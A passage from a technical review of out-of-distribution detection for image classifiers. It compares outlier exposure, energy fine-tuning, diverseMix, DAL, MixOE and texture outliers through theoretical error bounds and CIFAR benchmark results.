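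The binary detector does worse than the plain classifier on only two test sets, Tiny Images and the other CIFAR dataset. Both share their origin with the ID data, because both CIFAR datasets were drawn from Tiny Images. The network probably learned to recognise how OpenImages photographs look after shrinking, and then accepted anything that looked like a Tiny Images picture. If the network can tell the two collections apart, training it to reject dogs from OpenImages does not teach it to reject dogs from Tiny Images.

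The original OE experiments partly fit this explanation. With outliers from Tiny Images, OE lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 15.5 points, compared with 6.4 points here, though the two papers define FPR95 differently. But the same outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10, so matching the source isn't always enough.

### Why OE does not fail completely

OE does much better than the binary detector on the two difficult test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues' analysis gives a reason. Let q be the highest class probability that an ideal ID classifier would assign to an image, and K the number of classes. After ideal OE training, the largest softmax output is

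r × (q − 1/K) + 1/K.

The output therefore depends on the outliers through r and on the ordinary classifier through q. Suppose there are ten classes and the classifier alone would give an unfamiliar dog a top probability of 0.6. If training on the outliers makes the network set r to 0.2 for dogs, the output falls to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.20. If the training has no effect on dogs and r stays at 1, the output is still 0.6, and a threshold of 0.7 would still flag the dog as an outlier.

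Energy fine-tuning lacks this safeguard. The paper proves that its ideal solution ranks images by r alone, as a binary detector does. In the same experiments, energy fine-tuning raised FPR95 from 60.43% to 65.60% for CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on CIFAR-100, and from 80.55% to 92.76% for the reverse pair. This may help explain why training with the energy loss and texture outliers made Seifi and colleagues' smaller contrastive models much worse at detecting some images. It can't be the whole reason, because the same loss and textures improved their ordinary classifiers.

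The choice of loss matters less when the outliers are suitable. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained OE and closely related methods, whose mean FPR95s over five combinations of ID data and outliers were between 18.4% and 19.6%, compared with 60.8% for plain classifiers. They recommend combining r with the class probabilities when the test outliers are unknown, and report that this helps most if the training and test outliers differ greatly, as they do when SVHN supplies the training outliers.

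### A bound that rewards variety

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, offer a mathematical argument for varied outliers. They derive an upper limit on a detector's error that holds with high probability. In words, it is

test error ≤ training error + reducible error + shift error + terms for the network's complexity and the amount of data.

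The reducible error shrinks as the detector approaches an ideal solution for its training data, but the shift error remains however well training goes. The shift error is the most that a detector can disagree with an ideal detector for all OOD data while still being ideal on the ID data and the training outliers.

In the cat example, one detector might reject textures and accept dogs, while another rejects both. With only textures as outliers, both are ideal in training, so the shift error includes the first detector's mistakes. Adding dogs to the outliers rules out that detector. Yao and colleagues prove that adding new classes to an outlier set can't raise the upper limit.

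The proof assumes that every training outlier is OOD, which is false for contaminated sets. It also assumes that a detector ideal for all OOD data is ideal for the training outliers. Most importantly, it compares upper bounds on error, and a detector with a lower bound can still make more errors. The bound covers the worst detector that fits the training data, but training may produce a different one.

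Their method, diverseMix, makes a fixed outlier set more varied by blending pairs of outliers:

x̂ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j.

The method draws λ, the first image's share of the blend, from a beta distribution whose shape depends on how confidently the current network treats each outlier as ID. If the network's relative weights for the two images are 0.8 and 0.2, the first image makes up 80% of the blend on average. Training therefore concentrates on outliers that the network still tends to treat as ID. The guarantee also assumes that a sufficiently even blend of two classes belongs to neither.

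Yao and colleagues report that diverseMix lowered FPR95 by 24.4% on CIFAR-10 and 43.8% on CIFAR-100 compared with other advanced methods. These are relative changes, so a 43.8% reduction would take an FPR95 of 20% to about 11%. The results support blending as a training method, but they don't isolate the effect of variety, because diverseMix also selects for difficulty.

### A bound that depends on distance

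Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead measure how far the training outliers are from the OOD data that a deployed detector meets. They use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one would have to move the images in one collection to turn it into the other. Their limit on the expected loss is roughly

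best achievable training loss + α × L × W + terms that shrink with more ID images and more outliers.

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, α is the weight on the outlier loss, and L is the most that this loss can change when an image moves by one unit. If α is 0.5, L is 0.2 and W is 5, the gap between the two collections adds 0.5 to the limit. The result requires bounded losses and an outlier loss smooth enough for L to exist.

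DAL trains on the set of outliers with the highest loss within a distance ρ of the available set. If the available set is 5 from the true OOD data and ρ is 2, some set within range is at most 3 from that data. Searching over sets directly is impossible, so DAL changes each outlier's features in small steps that raise its loss, with a penalty for moving too far. Compared with ordinary OE, this lowered average FPR95 by 1.99 to 13.46 points on the CIFAR benchmarks.

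### What the bounds leave open about textures

Neither result predicts how well textures will work. Yao and colleagues define one outlier set as more varied than another only if it contains all the other's classes and some new ones. Neither DTD nor Tiny ImageNet contains all the other's classes, so the theorem can't rank them. It suggests that using both would be at least as safe as using either alone, but Seifi and colleagues didn't train on the two together.

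Applying DiverseMix to a texture dataset would widen its coverage of surfaces but wouldn't add objects. Blending stripes and dots may produce a new texture, but it won't produce a dog, so the outlier set would still lack unfamiliar animals.

In principle, researchers can use Wang and colleagues' limit to compare any two outlier sets, but they must first choose how to measure distance between images. If they measure it by content, textures seem further from unfamiliar objects than photographs of other objects do, so the limit would be looser for textures. However, Seifi and colleagues found textures and Tiny ImageNet about equally useful for CIFAR-10. This result is consistent with the theory, because a looser limit still allows the same error, but it shows that the limit is little help in choosing between the two sets.

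The limit also has a term inversely proportional to the square root of the number of outliers. For DTD's 5,640 images, this term would be about seven times as large as for 300,000 images from a comparably complex problem. In experiments, using only a few hundred or a thousand outliers reduced performance far less than a factor of seven might suggest, so this term is probably a small part of the error in practice.

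### How close the outliers should be

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives the clearest evidence for close outliers. Its generator learned to make images that look like the ID data but belong to none of its classes. The training objective rewards similarity to real ID images, as measured by the features of a pre-trained network, and disagreement among several classifiers.

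The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the classifiers' average output minus the average entropy of their separate outputs. If one classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1 and another gives "dog" a probability of 1, the measure is ln 2, or 0.69. If both give each class a probability of 0.5, the measure is zero, because their outputs are uncertain but identical. For CIFAR-100, the paper kept images that scored between 0.4 and 0.8, which removes those too similar to in-distribution images and those too different from them.

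Fine-tuning CIFAR-100 classifiers with different outlier sets gave the following AUROCs.

| Outlier set | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.52% | 81.84% | 78.98% | 80.54% |
| SVHN | 80.02% | 82.77% | 79.95% | 82.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.11% | 82.98% | – | – |
| Generated near outliers | 84.40% | 85.63% | 81.65% | 84.31% |

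The generated images give the best result in every column. They improve detection of CIFAR-10 by 2.7 and 3.8 points, on a dataset pair where textures and large photograph collections have either barely helped or made detection worse. One likely reason is that the generated outliers share the resolution, colours and patterns of the ID images, so the network can't use differences between sources to reject them.

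These figures need some caution. The table doesn't report variation between runs, and the Wide ResNet gains from CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ by only 0.2 points on Tiny ImageNet. The first figure for ResNet-50 is identical to that network's reported classification accuracy, so it may be a copying error.

### Varied outliers and very similar classes

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) studied a harder kind of near-OOD data. They trained classifiers that each covered between 90 and 200 types of a single category (aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds), and held out other types from the same category as fine-grained OOD data. A bird classifier, for instance, had to flag bird species it had never seen. They used images from the other three datasets as coarse OOD data.

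The outliers came from WebVision, a collection of web photographs. Zhang and colleagues removed 491,000 pictures related to the four subjects, which left about 1.9 million. They then compared ordinary OE with their own method, MixOE, which makes a new training image from an ID image and an outlier. It either blends the two or pastes part of one into the other, and gives the result the target

λ × (correct class) + (1 − λ) × (uniform distribution),

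where λ is the share of the ID image. With 200 classes and λ = 0.6, the target for the correct class is 0.6 + 0.4/200 = 0.602. The network's confidence should therefore fall gradually as the bird disappears.

The table shows the percentage-point increase over the MSP baseline in the share of OOD images each method detects, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The MixOE figures are for the version that uses pasting.

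| ID data | OE, coarse | OE, fine-grained | MixOE, coarse | MixOE, fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +27.6 | −1.3 | +28.0 | +8.0 |
| Cars | +12.5 | −3.6 | +12.5 | +12.8 |
| Butterflies | +4.9 | −1.8 | +5.4 | +7.4 |
| Birds | +29.3 | −1.0 | +23.2 | +4.3 |

Training with OE on WebVision's varied photographs did not improve fine-grained detection. The detectors saw only a small part of the collection, because fine-tuning was brief and MixOE used at most 70,000 of its images. The MixOE paper attributes OE's failure to where the images lie in a trained classifier's feature space. In two-dimensional plots, the WebVision outliers surround the coarse OOD images, though the two sets share no subjects. Many fine-grained OOD images lie next to or inside the ID classes, where there are few WebVision outliers. MixOE's composite images extend into that region.

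This is good support for coverage as an explanation, if we measure coverage in the network's features rather than by listing subjects. It also suggests a limit on what collected outliers can do. Even with MixOE, the bird detector catches only about 27% of unfamiliar species. The outliers do help, since mixing ID images only with each other brought smaller fine-grained gains and rarely improved coarse detection.

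MixOE doesn't need outliers that show objects, so a developer could try it with textures. Its graded target is probably essential, because in RODEO's experiments, photographs blended with ID images were much worse outliers for CIFAR-10 than plain photographs.

A smaller experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, shows the same dependence on similarity with very few outliers. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers to train a third output for OOD images. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD but did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

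### Why one similar image can still be a bad outlier

Close outliers did well in *Raising the Bar*, yet Liznerski and colleagues found that the worst single outliers often had colours like those of the normal images. Both results can hold because the ways a network can separate normal images from a single outlier are very different from the ways it can separate them from a large set.

An airplane detector trained with a single very blue picture as its only outlier can learn that blue is abnormal. With one outlier, the density ratio is 0/0 for almost every other image, so it doesn't determine how the detector should score them, and colour is an easy feature to use instead.

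When thousands of near outliers have the same range of colours as the ID images, the network can't use colour to tell them apart, so it has to find another difference, such as how the parts of an image fit together. Near outliers are useful when they rule out easy rules like this, but a single near outlier may instead lead the network to learn a misleading rule.

Closeness also means something different in the two studies. The single images resembled the normal class in colour, but nothing ensured that they differed from it in a useful way. The generated images had to look like ID data while making classifiers disagree about their class. The CIFAR-100 classifier also had to keep telling 100 classes apart, which requires features other than colour, while Liznerski and colleagues' detectors had no class labels.

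### Do textures teach a network to look for objects?

Training on texture outliers improved detection on several test sets that contain no texture images. A possible reason is that texture images, like many other OOD images, contain no recognisable object. A network that learns to reject images without one would then also reject some digits, scenes and documents, even though none of these appeared in training.

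Some of the texture results fit this explanation. For the larger CIFAR-100 network, textures improved detection of digits far more than blended ID features did, while the two had similar effects on the other test sets. Textures did not help that network detect CIFAR-10 images, which all show objects.

Other results fit the hypothesis poorly. The smaller CIFAR-10 detector improved by about five points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which consist mostly of objects, and became slightly worse on MNIST. The results for the near outliers in *Raising the Bar* also fit poorly. According to the paper, its generated ImageNet pictures contain patches of the original classes in an odd order, with nothing recognisable. If the CIFAR-100 versions are similar, outliers without objects can help a network reject real, unfamiliar objects.

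A different shared cue could explain this. Classifiers often rely on surface patterns, and Li and colleagues found that several networks trained on ImageNet are as confident about DTD's striped textures as about ID images. Methods based on the logits did little better than chance at detecting these textures. Training with textures as outliers penalises this confidence. The network may then rely more on shape, which could help it reject an unfamiliar animal whose fur resembles that of a known one. If so, textures would help whether or not the test image contains an object.

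An experiment could distinguish between the two ideas by training one detector on whole photographs of objects outside the ID classes, and an otherwise identical detector on textures made from the same photographs, with the same colours and local patterns but no object. If training on textures only makes a network detect missing objects, it should improve detection of empty scenes and surfaces but hardly improve detection of unfamiliar objects. If it makes the network rely less on surface patterns, it should improve detection of unfamiliar objects too.

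A quicker check, which needs no new training, is to erase the object from each OOD photograph, fill in the background and measure how the outlier score changes. If the hypothesis is right, the score should rise much more for a texture-trained detector than for the same network before texture training. None of the texture experiments described earlier includes either test.

Road scenes may involve the opposite cue. Methods for finding obstacles often use objects from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, as outliers by pasting them into street images. Shoeb and colleagues suggest that this may capture a broad notion of "objectness", though they also worry about overfitting to the pasted examples. In their comparison on real road obstacles, training with COCO outliers raised AUPR from 42.7% to 81.5% on one benchmark and from 36.9% to 85.4% on another. If the network has learned to flag unknown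 objects on the road, textures would be a poor replacement because the road itself is a texture.

Li and colleagues give reason to doubt that any single cue will be enough. Using a transformer trained on ImageNet, they selected the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from one OOD dataset of unfamiliar ImageNet objects. Keeping only those directions improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on DTD and on iNaturalist's plants and animals. The experiment involved no outlier training, but it shows that relying on features useful for detecting one kind of outlier can make another kind harder to detect.

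### The cost on altered images of known classes

A classifier may also receive images of familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as a cat in fog or a truck photographed with a different camera, and it should still classify them correctly. OE could interfere with this because it trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on images that differ from the ID data.

Li and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaging three runs. Their outliers were photographs from 597 ImageNet classes, the same set that OpenOOD v1.5 uses. They measured accuracy on STL-9 and CINIC-10, which show the CIFAR-10 classes in images from other sources, and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Outlier exposure (OE) lowered accuracy by over 10% across these datasets.

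Something in Li and colleagues' version of OE may have made it more harmful than usual, so the size of this loss may not be typical. They also report a significant loss on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, while OpenOOD v1.5 found a loss of only half a point with the same outliers and nearly the same training settings.

The source of the outliers could explain part of the damage. STL-10 (the source of STL-9) and CINIC-10 both include ImageNet images. A network that learned to be uncertain about anything resembling a shrunken ImageNet photograph would also be uncertain about ImageNet photographs of cats and trucks. CIFAR-10-C has no ImageNet images, though its blurred and pixelated images might resemble badly resized photographs.

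In Li and colleagues' experiments, detection improved on most OOD test sets but not on MNIST. They attribute the lack of improvement on MNIST to how much digits differ from natural photographs. But photographic outliers can help detect digits, since Tiny ImageNet lowered FPR95 on MNIST in Seifi and colleagues' comparison of it with textures.

Whether synthetic and texture outliers harm a detector's performance on altered ID images, as real outliers can, probably depends on what they share with those images. Textures may be among the safer choices for images from new cameras or collections, because those images still show the known object and the textures contain no such objects. Textures could do more harm when fog, blur or noise hides the object and leaves mostly a surface.

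Noise and corrupted training images look riskier as outliers. Pseudo-Outlier Exposure trains a network to reject speckled and blurred copies of images from its own classes, but CIFAR-10-C contains noisy and blurred images that the network should still classify. Techapanurak and colleagues saw accuracy on clean images fall by 2.6 points when they treated all corrupted images as outliers. Their graded labels, or those used in MixOE, should reduce the conflict because the label of a mildly altered image still gives most of its weight to the original class. PixMix avoids the conflict more directly by keeping the full original label.

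These are predictions, since the experiments with textures, noise and generated outliers described earlier mostly report accuracy only on ordinary test images, if at all. Testing them would take little compute. Anyone with a texture-trained CIFAR-10 classifier could run it on CIFAR-10-C and compare its accuracy with that of the same network before texture training.
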